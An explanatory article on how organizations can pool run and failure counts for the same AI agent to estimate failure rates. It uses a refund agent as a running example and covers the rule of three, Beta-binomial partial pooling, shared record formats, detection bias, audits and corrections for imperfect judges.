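# Pooling Reliability Evidence about AI Agents across Organizations

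## What one organization can learn from another's use of the same agent

An AI agent is a program built around a language model that carries out tasks by acting in other software, such as looking up an order, changing a booking or sending money. Many organizations run the same agents, but each sees only the agent's successes and failures in its own work. Pooling reliability evidence means combining these records to estimate how often an agent fails, so that an organization can decide how much to let the agent do alone. Medicine and heavy industry have pooled failure records for decades, but organizations have hardly begun to do this for AI agents.

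Suppose a retailer uses an agent that reads a customer's complaint, checks the order and prepares a refund, which an employee must approve before any money moves. After a month, the employee has checked 50 refunds and found nothing wrong. Other companies have used the same agent for 10,000 refunds, of which four went wrong. The retailer would like to drop the employee's approval, but it will accept at most one wrong refund in a thousand. MLCommons, a consortium that builds AI benchmarks, asked experts what evaluations a decision-maker would need in 2026 before launching an agent that could place an order or issue a refund. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models, partly on simulated customer service, and found that incorrect charges and refunds were the most common violation across all of them.

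### The agent and its surroundings

The retailer is a deployer, an organization that uses an agent for its own tasks. The developer is the company that built the model or agent. The retailer needs to know about a specific agent configuration, which is the model version together with its instructions, tools, permissions and surrounding software. A product name doesn't identify the configuration precisely enough, because a change to any of those parts can change how often the agent fails. Rabanser and colleagues ran each of their benchmarks with a single scaffold, the software that connects a model to its tools, and they warn that other scaffolds could give qualitatively different results. Permissions also matter. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) treats an agent with read-only credentials in a test environment as a different risk from the same product with production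 credentials.

Even an identical configuration can fail at different rates in different deployment contexts. The deployment context is the set of tasks, users, data, tools and human checks amid which a deployer runs the agent. *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (Milletarì and Kundu, 2026) gives an example in which only the mix of tasks changes. An agent succeeds 20% of the time on one task and 80% of the time on another. If the first task makes up three quarters of the work, the agent succeeds in 0.75 × 0.2 + 0.25 × 0.8 = 35% of attempts. If it makes up one quarter, the agent succeeds in 65%. Success rates could differ in the same way between a shop whose refunds are mostly simple returns and one whose refunds involve discounts, vouchers and part-used subscriptions.

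A run is one attempt by the agent at one task, ending in success or failure. Exposure is the number of runs, or hours of operation, in which a failure could have occurred. If the retailer's agent also answered 2,000 questions about opening hours, those conversations don't count toward its exposure for wrong refunds.

The autonomy decision is the deployer's choice of which actions an agent may take without human approval. Rabanser and colleagues argue that deployers should demand more reliability as they give an agent more autonomy, because an agent that succeeds on 90% of tasks and fails unpredictably on the rest may be a useful assistant to someone who checks its work but unacceptable when nobody does.

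### How little fifty clean runs establish

If every run fails with the same probability *p*, and no run's outcome affects another's, the number of failures in *n* runs follows the binomial distribution, as does the number of heads in *n* tosses of a weighted coin. The chance of seeing no failures is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. An agent that fails once in a thousand runs therefore has about a 95% chance of completing 50 runs without a failure, and an agent that fails once in a hundred runs has about a 61% chance. Either agent would probably have produced the retailer's month without failures.

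A cautious reader can use that record of 50 clean runs to find the highest value of *p* that is still plausible. *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies* (Carter and Woolson, 2004) derives this limit for small medical trials by setting (1 − *p*)ⁿ equal to 0.05, which gives a 95% upper limit of 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*). For 50 runs the limit is 5.8%. Because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is very close to −3, the limit is approximately 3/*n*, which is known as the rule of three. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommended the rule, for *n* above 30, to surgeons reporting series of operations with no complications.

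The retailer would need about 3,000 clean runs to rule out a failure rate above 1 in 1,000. At 50 runs a month that would take five years, and the developer will surely have replaced the model by then. A single failure would raise the requirement to about 4,700 runs. The retailer's record so far does not exclude a failure rate of 5.8%, which would mean 35 wrong refunds a year out of 600. Public benchmarks do not provide enough evidence either. The customer-service benchmark that Rabanser and colleagues used had 26 tasks without known grading errors, and they ran each five times under baseline conditions. A perfect score on all 130 runs would leave an upper limit of about 2.3% on the failure rate, and even that is too optimistic because repeated attempts at the same 26 tasks are not independent trials.

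The usual "plus or minus" error bar is misleading here. Its width depends on the square root of *p*(1 − *p*)/*n*, where *p* is the observed rate and *n* is the number of trials, so a record without failures gets an error bar of zero width, which wrongly suggests certainty. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, simulated thousands of small evaluations and found that these error bars also contain the true rate too rarely in general. With 100 questions, nominal 95% intervals contained it only 92.5% of the time.

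The rule of three assumes that cases are independent and that failures are detected, and a deployer can easily break either condition. If most of the 50 refunds concerned one recalled kettle, the retailer has seen something closer to one case than to 50. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises anyone reading a report of zero events to ask how thoroughly the investigators looked, as well as how many patients they followed and for how long. Customers complain about refunds that are too small but rarely about ones that are too large, so a retailer that learns of errors from complaints will record some failures as successes.

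Combining evidence from several deployers takes a fuller description of what is known about *p* than a single upper limit, and the Beta distribution provides that description. It is a curve over the possible failure rates, from 0 to 1, that is higher where a rate is more plausible. Two numbers, *a* and *b*, set its shape. Its average is *a*/(*a* + *b*), and it narrows as *a* + *b* grows. Beta(1, 1) is flat, meaning that every failure rate is equally plausible. Each failure adds one to *a*, and each success adds one to *b*. Starting from the flat curve, the retailer's 50 successful runs give Beta(1, 51), which has an average of 1.9% and puts 95% of its area below 5.7%, almost the same limit as before. In simulations by Bowyer and colleagues, intervals built this way performed well even on small samples.

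Since *a* and *b* work like counts of failures and successes, an organization can include evidence from elsewhere by adding to these counts. People disagree about how much to add.

### Three ways to treat other deployers' runs

A deployer can leave out other organizations' runs and rely on its own record. One reason to do so is that only local runs come from the local context. *READY or Not* (2026), on deploying agents in companies, ties its reliability claims to a particular workflow, system and oversight policy, and rejects the idea of a score for the model apart from these. Another reason is that the deployer may not know what the other companies counted. Their four wrong refunds might be all the mistakes their agents made, or only those that a human reviewer missed. But a retailer that relies on local runs alone starts from the flat curve, on which a failure rate above 50% is as plausible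 as one below it, and the other companies' 10,000 mostly successful refunds are strong evidence against that.

At the other extreme, the retailer can treat all 10,050 runs as one body of evidence, which statisticians call complete pooling. This is right if every deployer has the same failure rate, an assumption that is tempting because the software is identical. Pooling makes the estimate much more precise, but the retailer's own 50 runs then hardly affect the estimate. If its agent had mishandled three of the 50 refunds, a rate of 6%, the combined rate would still be 7 in 10,050, or 0.07%. The managers would see a figure comfortably below their threshold while the agent was losing money. Collecting more outside runs would make this worse. As Milletarì and Kundu point out about benchmarks, more attempts cannot correct an unrepresentative task mix.

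The remaining option is to give outside runs less weight than local ones, with more weight for those from similar contexts. A tutorial for Stan, a statistical programming language, illustrates why a compromise can beat both extremes. It uses the records of 18 baseball players in 1970, each after 45 attempts to hit. The three players with the best early records had succeeded 40%, 38% and 36% of the time, against about 27% for the whole group. Over the rest of the season they succeeded 35%, 30% and 28% of the time, so their early records were too high as predictions and the group average was too low. Some of the other players finished outside the range between their early record and the group average, so a compromise can predict an individual's results poorly even where it improves predictions across the group.

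*Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* takes a compatible position on agents. A shared assessment can feed into the profiles of many deployments, which saves money, but each deployment still needs its own profile. McGregor, Nathani and colleagues (2025), in *Agentic Product Maturity Ladder V0.1*, would instead use common benchmarks to screen out weak products, then have each deployer test the few that remain for the risks specific to its business. This avoids having to quantify similarity, but it leaves the deployer's final test as short of runs as the retailer's.

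The table below shows the Beta distribution results for the three treatments of the refund evidence. The last row counts each outside run as a quarter of a local one.

| Treatment of outside runs | Runs counted | Failures counted | Average estimate | 95% upper limit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ignore them | 50 | 0 | 1.9% | 5.7% |
| Count them in full | 10,050 | 4 | 0.05% | 0.09% |
| Count them at a quarter | 2,550 | 1 | 0.08% | 0.19% |

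If the managers want the upper limit below 0.1%, the agent can issue refunds alone only if the other organization's records are counted in full. The same records can therefore support opposite decisions, depending on how similar the two organizations' uses of the agent are judged to be. The weight of one quarter in the table is a guess. The formulas for partial pooling replace it with a weight that depends on how much failure rates differ among deployers.

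A little evidence helps show which similarities between organizations deserve the most weight. *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026) describes tests of two AI models on cybersecurity tasks, analysed with a statistical model that lets results for one AI model inform the estimates for the other. The choice of benchmark affected success more than any other factor, while changing the prompt or removing individual tools had no significant effect. The tests covered only two models and one kind of work, but they suggest asking about another deployer's tasks before asking about its prompts.

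### Failure rates, incident lists and what organizations share

All of these calculations need the number of failures and the number of runs from each deployer. An incident report usually describes a single failure or near miss and leaves out the number of runs, so a collection of reports gives no rate. Two deployers could have identical lists of three wrong refunds, but the failure rate would be 1% for one with 300 runs and 0.01% for one with 30,000. Drug safety has long had the same problem. According to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, under regulatory guidance, companies should not calculate how common a side effect is from the reports that doctors and patients choose to send in.

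For AI, even the failure count is uncertain. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) defines an incident to include both real harms and near misses, and notes that there was no consensus definition as of July 2025. NIST, the US standards agency, has presented a working draft of an international standard, ISO/IEC 25870, that would set a minimum list of data elements for an incident report.

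Most of the sharing under way in December 2026 concerns incidents. The AI Incident Database has collected public accounts of harm for years, but its founder, McGregor (2026), writes in *Notes for the Growing AI Safety Ecosystem* that the companies best placed to contribute hold back for fear of lawsuits. He adds that the EU's AI Act and California's SB 53 require reports of only the most serious cases. The *Agent Incident Registry*, run by the security vendor Enkrypt AI, lists agent failures and separates real harm from researchers' demonstrations. In August, the Linux Foundation's *Proposing the SAFE Working Group* (2026) opened for comment a proposed Shared AI Findings Exchange (SAFE), which would take confidential reports of security incidents and near misses. Axios' *Tech companies propose tracking rogue AI agents* (2026) lists preserving prompts, tool calls and permissions among the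 draft's requirements but does not mention run totals.

The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) describes an agreement under which six developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, also share information with each other about vulnerabilities, threats and dangerous capabilities. This information is useful for fixing security holes, but it doesn't help estimate how often an agent gets a refund amount wrong.

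Two efforts come closer to supplying exposure. Kapoor et al. (2026), in *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, published all their agent logs, so anyone can count the runs, but these were benchmark attempts that involved no deployer's customers. *Adoption Telemetry* (2026) invites companies to pool anonymized data from working deployments under neutral governance. It focuses on how far employees have adopted AI tools, and was still looking for founding partners in August 2026.

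None of these schemes yet collects both failures and the number of runs from the organizations that deploy agents. A developer that hosts an agent could count runs across all its customers, but it often would not learn which refunds were wrong. For now, the retailer would have to ask the other companies for their figures and check whether they define a run and a failure the same way.

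## Recording runs, failures and context in the same way

Before the retailer can use the other companies' 10,000 refunds, it has to know that they counted results in the same way. One company may record a success as soon as the money goes out, while another waits until someone has checked the amount. A pool (outcome records shared by several deployers) therefore needs a common format, and the table below gives a minimal one. Each record covers one agent configuration doing one type of task over a set period, such as a month of refunds, so it contains counts rather than customers' conversations.

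| Field | What the retailer might enter | What goes wrong without it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Configuration and version | Exact versions of the model, instructions, tools and connecting software | Results from a version nobody uses any more count towards the current one |
| Task type | Refunds for physical goods, with a definition of a wrong refund | Easy and hard work merge into one rate |
| Permissions | Can propose refunds up to $200 but cannot send money | A failure that was harmless at one company could be costly at another |
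| Human review in force | An employee approves every refund | Errors that people prevented look like the agent's successes |
| Number of runs | 50 refunds started, including abandoned ones | Nobody can calculate a rate |
| Failures by severity | None minor, none serious | A refund one cent short counts the same as a payment to a stranger |
| Detection method | Employee's check, customer complaints, random audits | Companies that look harder seem to have worse agents |
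| Dates | 1 to 30 November 2026 | Old evidence passes for current evidence |

Task type is probably the hardest field to fill in. Engineers usually define reliability as the probability that a system works without failure for a stated period under stated conditions. Rabanser and colleagues argue that this definition does not yet apply to AI agents, because it is unclear what counts as a failure, users can ask for almost anything, and the surrounding software and data keep changing. These problems are a good reason to distrust a single failure rate for an agent as a whole, but they matter less for a narrow task with a written definition. Deployers could agree that a refund is wrong if it goes to the wrong person, has the wrong amount or breaks the shop's policy, though each deployer would still handle a different mix of refunds.

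The permissions field should state whether anyone can reverse the agent's actions. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026) sorted 695 documented incidents into 12 types of failure and found every type at both autonomy levels it compared. Failures at the two levels differed in their form, their reach and whether the user could undo them.

Deployers have to supply the number of runs, because the model's developer often cannot. Anthropic can follow whole workflows in Claude Code, its own coding agent. When other companies build agents on its models, it sees individual actions but cannot reconstruct the longer sequences they belong to.

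Records need dates because an agent can change even when nobody has deliberately changed it. Zhang and Esposito (2026), in *Reliability of AI Agents*, followed an agent that interviews job applicants by video for the recruiting firm micro1. Its measured reliability changed noticeably between the firm's own software updates. They estimate that after about five weeks, an evaluation is uncertain by as much as the largest change from any update. The estimate is imprecise and rests on a few abrupt shifts, but it suggests keeping records monthly rather than yearly.

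### What a success count misses

Rabanser and colleagues divide reliability into four dimensions, which they drew from fields such as aviation and nuclear power. Consistency is whether an agent behaves the same way when it repeats a task. Robustness is whether it still works when the wording or conditions change. Predictability is whether its stated confidence predicts its results. Safety covers how often it breaks rules and how much harm follows.

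They measured these with twelve metrics on τ-bench, the customer-service simulation, and on 165 tasks from GAIA, a test for general assistants. They repeated every task five times, gave each model five paraphrases of each task, changed the format of dates and data, and made the model's tools fail with a probability of 20%. Afterwards they asked the agent to rate its confidence from 0 to 100, and another AI model looked for rule violations and rated their severity.

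In February 2026, Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan reported in *New Paper* that 14 models scored between 30% and 75% for consistency of outcome. Those scores were too low, because the original formula gave zero to any task on which the five attempts didn't all have the same outcome. The corrected score is (2*p* − 1)², where *p* is the share of attempts that succeed. An agent that succeeds four times out of five now gets 0.36 for that task, and one that always succeeds or always fails gets 1.

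Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker* has the corrected results. In late November 2026 it listed 15 models, with outcome consistency scores between 0.55 and 0.87. The newest models, from mid-2026, were clearly more accurate than earlier ones, but on GAIA neither GPT-5.5 nor Claude Opus 4.7 was more reliable than its predecessor.

A success count misses much of this. Suppose two agents each handle 60% of refund requests correctly. One always fails on the same kinds of request, so the shop can send those to a person. The other might approve a given customer's refund on three of five attempts and refuse it on the other two. A deployer can't easily tell the two agents apart from its own records, because real requests don't come up repeatedly under identical conditions.

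The count also doesn't measure predictability. The most accurate agent on the tracker succeeded 80% of the time, but its confidence was barely better than chance at separating successes from failures. In a random pair of one success and one failure, it would have reported more confidence in the success only 54% of the time. Robustness does affect the count, because customers phrase requests differently and tools break, but the count reflects only the conditions that a particular deployer encountered. Paraphrasing the instructions reduced some models' accuracy by almost a quarter.

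Safety is the easiest dimension to add to a shared record. An agent might change a booking correctly after skipping the identity check, and a success count would include that run. Deployers should count broken rules even when the customer got the right result, and report the number of failures at each level of severity without averaging them into a score. Rabanser and colleagues keep safety out of their overall reliability score because an average can hide rare but severe failures. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) also proposes assessing recoverability for agents that act on outside systems.

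How much the other dimensions matter depends on the failure rate. Rabanser and colleagues think these dimensions would stop mattering for high-stakes autonomous work somewhere between 99.9% and 99.999% accuracy. The retailer's limit of one wrong refund in a thousand is at the bottom of that range, so the retailer may get most of what it needs from a failure rate split by severity.

### What investigators need to find a cause

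Counts can show that an agent fails more often at one company than at another, but not why. Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025), in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, list what an investigator would need. Activity logs contain all inputs and outputs of the model and the software around it, including the model's written reasoning. System details include the exact version, settings and change history. Tool information covers what each tool allowed the agent to do and what errors it returned. In one of their examples, a support agent gives customers generic advice because a limit on requests sometimes stops it from looking up their orders. Without the tool's error messages, an investigator would probably blame the model.

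Ezell and colleagues propose that every incident report include versions, non-sensitive settings and tool descriptions. Developers and deployers would keep the full logs and show them to investigators on request. A pool could work the same way, giving each failure a reference number that points to the deployer's logs.

AI providers' logs may not last long enough to investigate a failure. When Ezell and colleagues wrote, Anthropic kept inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and both Anthropic and OpenAI offered some customers agreements to store nothing. A retailer that learns of a wrong refund six weeks later would need to have kept its own copy of the logs.

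### Why careful deployers look worse

Suppose an agent gets 5% of refunds wrong at each of two companies. One company's checks catch 90% of the errors, so it reports a failure rate of 4.5%. The other company's checks catch 30%, so it reports 1.5%. The agent is equally reliable at both, but it appears to fail three times as often at the company with better checks.

The same thing happened with blood clots after surgery in American hospitals. In *Evaluation of surveillance bias*, Bilimoria, Chung and colleagues (2013) compared 2,786 hospitals that differed in how often they scanned patients for clots. After adjustment for patients' risks, the quarter that scanned least recorded 5.0 clots per 1,000 patients, and the quarter that scanned most recorded 13.5. Hospitals with more signs of quality, such as accreditations, gave preventive treatment slightly more often but still recorded more clots.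 Payment schemes were about to use these rates to reward good hospitals.

*Timing of pharmacological thromboprophylaxis in severe traumatic brain injury* reviewed studies of patients with brain injuries. Doctors found clots in 5.5% of patients when they scanned only on suspicion, and in 20.7% in a study that scanned everyone twice a week. Yet routine scanning has not reduced the number of clots that reach the lungs, so some of the extra clots may not have mattered much. A thorough audit of an agent will likewise turn up many trivial errors, so it's safer to compare companies on serious failures than on all failures together.

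Reviewers who look equally hard can still disagree. At micro1, one reviewer flagged critical failures in 5.0% of interviews and another in 2.0%, and a gap of 2.2 percentage points remained within the same batches. The reviewer who flagged fewer critical failures was stricter on the rest of the scoring form, so a single adjustment for leniency would not have worked. When this reviewer joined partway through, average scores stayed flat even though the agent was improving. The two reviewers agreed well about events, such as whether the video froze, but poorly about matters of degree, such as whether a pause was too long. This favours definitions of failure like "wrong amount" over ones like "poor service". Zhang and Esposito recommend giving part of every batch to two reviewers so that a firm can measure how they differ. In a pool, reviewers at different companies could likewise grade some of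 the same runs.

### Correcting the count with random audits

A company that knows what share of failures its checks catch can divide its reported failure rate by that share to estimate its actual rate. In the refund example, both companies get 5% (4.5% ÷ 0.9 and 1.5% ÷ 0.3). To learn the share, a company has to look for missed failures in a random sample of the runs it believed were successes.

Suppose the less careful company has handled 10,000 refunds and its ordinary checks found 150 errors. It picks 400 of the remaining 9,850 refunds at random, checks each thoroughly and finds 14 errors, or 3.5%. That rate implies about 345 missed errors among the 9,850. Adding the 150 known errors gives 495, or 4.9% of all refunds, so the ordinary checks caught about 30% of the errors. Because the audit was small, the true rate could plausibly be from 3.6% to 7.2%. The company should therefore report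 the corrected rate, how many runs it audited and how many errors it found, so that the pool operator, which receives and analyses the records, can take the uncertainty into account.

Many companies use a second AI model to judge an agent's work, and such a judge also raises false alarms. The Rogan–Gladen correction, which comes from medical screening, handles both kinds of error:

true failure rate = (reported rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

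Sensitivity is the share of real failures that the judge flags, and specificity is the share of good runs that it passes. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) estimates both from a human-labelled sample. If a judge flags 30% of failures and 1% of good runs, a true failure rate of 5% produces a reported rate of 2.45%. Correcting the reported rate for the judge's errors gives (0.0245 − 0.01) / (0.30 − 0.01), which is the true rate of 5%.

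The correction needs a reasonably good judge and enough labels. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) explains that the result becomes unstable when the denominator is close to zero, meaning that the judge is hardly better than guessing. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026) had only three labelled examples of one kind for a film catalogue, and three of its four corrected rates were negative. A judge's overall accuracy is also a poor guide to its quality. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) points out that a judge that approves almost everything will look accurate if the agent is usually right, as the retailer hopes it is.

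The formula is useless when a judge reports no failures. Zhang, Wang and Lei (2026), in *Catching One in Five*, studied a deployed agent that takes orders for a coffee brand in Singapore. In 100 generated test conversations, the automated check reported no failures, but human review confirmed 23 defects. The AI judge had detected many of the problems. In a set of 220 conversations, it wrote notes about suspected bugs in 125, but those notes didn't affect the pass-or-fail result, which depended only on crashes and a few fixed rules. The detection field should therefore describe what triggers a recorded failure, since "AI judge" would have been misleading here.

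Human auditors also miss defects. When two people separately read 80 of the coffee agent's conversations, they disagreed eight times, and in seven of those cases one of them had overlooked a real defect. A corrected rate is therefore more likely to be too low than too high.

Audits also help less when failures are rare. If the retailer's agent makes one undetected error in a thousand refunds, an audit of 400 apparent successes has about a 67% chance of finding no errors. By the rule of three, that result would still be consistent with errors in up to 0.75% of apparent successes. Pooling might help. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* notes that a judge's measured error rates can carry over from one model to another if the judge treats both alike. Deployers that use the same judge could combine their audits on a similar assumption.

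### Counting failures that people prevent

Suppose the retailer's employee had corrected three of the 50 refunds before approving them. Customers would have received 50 correct payments, and a record of final outcomes would show no failures. If another company relied on this record and let the agent pay customers directly, about 6% of its refunds might be wrong.

The record should instead show whether the agent's proposal succeeded or failed. The retailer would count how many proposals the employee approved, changed and rejected, then check whether each changed or rejected proposal was wrong, since the employee may have been mistaken or generous. Waymo faced this problem with the human operators in its self-driving cars. Whenever an operator took over, the company simulated what would have happened otherwise. *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (2020) reports both the simulated and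 the real collisions over more than 6.1 million miles.

This is straightforward for refunds, because a second person can check the proposed amount against the policy. In a longer task, an early intervention changes everything that follows and can spoil a run that was going well. *Accurate Failure Prediction in Agents Does Not Imply Effective Failure Prevention* (2026) recommends a pilot of 50 to 100 tasks that compares results with and without intervention. The pilot measures the share of failing runs that intervention rescues, *r*, and the share of successful runs that it disrupts, *d*. If the agent fails with probability *p*, intervening rescues *pr* of all runs and disrupts (1 − *p*)*d*, so it helps only when *p* is greater than *d*/(*r* + *d*). With *r* at 40% and *d* at 10%, intervention helps only if the agent fails more than 20% of the time. The runs without intervention also give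 the failure rate that a deployer needs when considering whether to remove the human check. If the agent's actions can't be undone, the pilot should take place in a simulation.

Reviewers also let some errors through. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues that people cannot reliably catch agents' mistakes by reviewing outputs alone. The assumed success rate of human review can have a large effect on results. When *READY or Not* lowered it from 90% to 80%, the average share of cases that needed review rose by 23 percentage points to 76%. Of the 496 policies it tested for deciding which cases to review, 311 ended up sending every case to a person.

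A deployer can measure what share of errors its reviewers catch by adding known errors to their queue. If an employee corrects 40 of the 1,000 refunds an agent proposes and catches 80% of the planted errors, the agent probably got about 50 refunds wrong, and ten of them were issued. The record should also include how often review actually happens. According to Anthropic figures reported by CFA UK, a professional body for investment analysts, new Claude Code users let the agent act without approving each step in about 20% of sessions, and experienced users did so in more than 40%.

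### Wrong grades and missing runs

A wrong answer key can make an agent look better or worse than it is. In τ-bench, 24 of the 50 airline tasks had wrong answers, ambiguous instructions or similar faults. When Rabanser and colleagues dropped those tasks, the models' accuracy rose significantly. On GAIA, agents could score higher than they should have, because they were able to find the answers in a data file or on public websites until the researchers blocked access. A deployer that grades refunds against an outdated policy will make the same error on every affected run, and collecting more runs won't fix it.

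Leaving runs out can distort a failure rate even more. In another set of 381 conversations, the coffee brand's agent gave no response in 121. Counting these as failures gives a rate of 32%. A company that excluded them as technical faults would report 260 conversations and no failures. Retries have a similar effect. If an agent fails 5% of the time, retries once after a failure and records only the last attempt, its apparent failure rate falls to 0.25%, assuming the attempts are independent.

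To prevent this, deployers can number each run when it starts, before anyone knows how it will end, and report an outcome for every number. The possible outcomes need to include "abandoned" and "unknown". If the other companies had started 10,000 refunds, found four errors and never checked 2,000 of the rest, their failure rate could be between 0.04% and 20.04%.

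## Estimating each deployer's failure rate with partial pooling

In partial pooling, the pool operator estimates each deployer's failure rate from its own records and the pool's, weighted by how informative each is. The more the rates differ between deployers, the less useful one deployer's runs are for estimating another's rate. Once deployers count runs and failures in the same way, the operator can measure these differences in the pooled records and use them to calculate the weights instead of guessing.

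Suppose several travel companies use the same agent to change customers' bookings, and the average failure rate across the companies is 2%. At company A, the agent has made 50 changes without a failure. It has failed on 12 of 200 changes at company B and on 5 of 5,000 at company C. Company D has not started using the agent yet.

### The beta-binomial model

Each company has a true failure rate *p*, which nobody can observe directly. The beta-binomial model assumes that these rates vary from company to company according to a Beta distribution, Beta(*a*, *b*). Earlier, a Beta distribution described what one retailer knew about its own agent, but here it describes a whole population of deployers. Its average, μ = *a*/(*a* + *b*), is the pool mean. The sum κ = *a* + *b* is larger when the true rates lie closer together. With a pool mean of 2% and κ = 200, the distribution is Beta(4, 196), and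 95% of companies have true rates between 0.55% and 4.3%.

A company's record then depends on its true rate and on luck. The chance of *x* failures in *n* runs follows the binomial distribution, so it is proportional to *p*ˣ(1 − *p*)ⁿ⁻ˣ. The height of the Beta curve at *p* is proportional to *p*ᵃ⁻¹(1 − *p*)ᵇ⁻¹. Bayes' theorem, the rule for updating a belief with new evidence, multiplies the two:

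*p*ᵃ⁻¹(1 − *p*)ᵇ⁻¹ × *p*ˣ(1 − *p*)ⁿ⁻ˣ = *p*ᵃ⁺ˣ⁻¹(1 − *p*)ᵇ⁺ⁿ⁻ˣ⁻¹

The product is another Beta curve, Beta(*a* + *x*, *b* + *n* − *x*). Statisticians call the curve before the update the prior and the curve after it the posterior. Every company in the example begins as if it had already seen 4 failures and 196 successes, then adds its own. The average of the posterior is (*a* + *x*)/(κ + *n*), which is the same as

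estimate = [*n*/(*n* + κ)] × own rate + [κ/(*n* + κ)] × pool mean

The weight on a company's own data is therefore *n*/(*n* + κ), where κ is the prior's strength in runs. If a company has κ runs, the estimate weights its own record and the pool equally.

| Company | Own record | Own rate | Weight on own data | Posterior | Estimate | 95% upper limit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 0 in 50 | 0% | 20% | Beta(4, 246) | 1.6% | 3.08% |
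| B | 12 in 200 | 6.0% | 50% | Beta(16, 384) | 4.0% | 5.73% |
| C | 5 in 5,000 | 0.10% | 96% | Beta(9, 5191) | 0.17% | 0.28% |
| D | No runs | None | 0% | Beta(4, 196) | 2.0% | 3.85% |

The movement from a company's own rate toward the pool mean is called shrinkage. It raises A's estimate from 0% to 1.6% and lowers B's from 6% to 4%. A's upper limit is much lower than the 5.7% that the retailer got from the same record of 50 clean runs, because the retailer started from a flat curve. C keeps 96% of the weight on its own data, yet its estimate is still 73% higher than its own rate because the pool mean is 20 times that rate. D can plan its first month around 2%, with some allowance for a rate near 4%.

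The value of κ does not grow with the number of runs in the pool. Another million bookings from the existing members would show more precisely how their rates vary, but if κ really is 200, A would still start with the equivalent of 200 runs. When the retailer counted 10,000 outside refunds in full, it in effect set κ to 10,000.

Researchers already use this kind of model on agents within a single project. Milletarì and Kundu describe an agent's results at two levels, with tasks drawn from a population and repeated runs of each task, so tasks take the place of companies. *Bayesian-Agent* (2026) keeps a Beta curve for each of an agent's reusable procedures, or skills. It retires a skill when the failure count, including the prior's share, is at least four and the estimated chance of success is below 45%. These projects control their own data, so they don't have to reconcile different organizations'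 ways of counting.

### Why the total error falls

Observed failure rates vary more than true ones because luck adds to the real differences between companies. The companies with the highest and lowest observed rates usually have true rates closer to the middle, so moving all the estimates toward the middle corrects for luck on average.

If the true rates follow the Beta curve, the average squared error of the shrunken estimate (its squared difference from the true rate) is *n*/(*n* + κ) times that of the company's own rate. This fraction is also the weight the estimate gives to the company's own data. Shrinkage cuts the average squared error by 80% for companies with 50 runs, by 50% for those with 200, and by only 4% for those with 5,000. Small deployers therefore have the most to gain from a pool, and large ones need another reason to join.

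Charles Stein, an American statistician, proved in 1955 that shrinkage can help even without a curve for the true values. Hill, Heger and Koen (1984), in *The Application of Stein and Related Parametric Empirical Bayes Estimators*, give an account of the result. Take *k* quantities, each measured once with normally distributed error of the same known variance *V*. The obvious estimate of each quantity is its own measurement. If *k* is at least three, moving every measurement toward a fixed point by a suitable amount gives a lower expected total squared error, whatever the true values are. In a later version, by the statistician Dennis Lindley, the measurements move toward their own average. The fraction of the distance they move is

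(*k* − 3)*V* / Σ(*Xᵢ* − *X̄*)²

where *Xᵢ* is a measurement and *X̄* is the average of them all. The numerator reflects how much scatter error alone would produce, and the denominator is the scatter that actually appears. If the measurements differ by little more than error would explain, they move a long way. If they differ by much more, they hardly move.

Stein's guarantee applies to the total error across all the quantities. Hill and colleagues point out that, for fixed true rates, no such guarantee is possible for each one separately. One is possible only if we also assume that the rates come from a common distribution. In the travel example, shrinkage lowers the expected error of the estimate for a company with 50 runs if the company's true rate is between about 0.6% and 6.2%, which includes about 96% of companies on the Beta(4, 196) curve. Outside that range, shrinkage raises the expected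 error. A company that already knows it is unusual therefore has less reason to accept the pool's estimate.

### Learning κ from the records

An operator can estimate κ by comparing the scatter in the observed failure rates with the scatter expected from luck. Suppose 20 travel companies each have 200 runs, their average failure rate is 2%, and their observed rates have a standard deviation of 1.40 percentage points. If all had the same true rate, luck would give a standard deviation of √(0.02 × 0.98/200), or 0.99 percentage points. Variances (squared standard deviations) add, so the operator subtracts the variance due to luck from the observed variance, which leaves 1.40² − 0.99², or about 0.98. The true rates therefore have a standard deviation of roughly one percentage point. For a Beta curve, κ equals μ(1 − μ) divided by the variance of the true rates, minus one, or about 200 here.

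This approach is the method of moments. When companies have different numbers of runs, an operator can instead use maximum likelihood, which finds the curve under which the whole set of records is most probable. The probability of one company's record, averaged over the curve, is

C(*n*, *x*) × B(*a* + *x*, *b* + *n* − *x*) / B(*a*, *b*)

where C(*n*, *x*) is the number of ways to choose which *x* of the *n* runs failed, and B is a standard function that makes the area under a Beta curve equal one. The operator multiplies these probabilities across companies and searches for the values of *a* and *b* that make the product largest.

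We can use the same formula to check whether a record fits the curve. If Beta(4, 196) were right, only about one company in 4,000 would do as well as C over 5,000 runs. In a pool of a few dozen companies, C's record would be a strong sign that a single Beta curve is too simple. Perhaps some companies handle only easy changes and form a separate cluster near 0.1%. Tironi, Maia Polo and Mesquita (2026), in *Few Trials, Many Metrics*, fit a mixture of several Beta curves to AI test results by maximum likelihood, and use a statistical criterion to decide how many curves the data support. On mathematics and science benchmarks, the mixture predicted repeated success better than raw rates did when extrapolating beyond the number of attempts observed. Raw rates were preferable once there were enough attempts to measure the quantity directly. With 5,000 runs, C is close to having enough.

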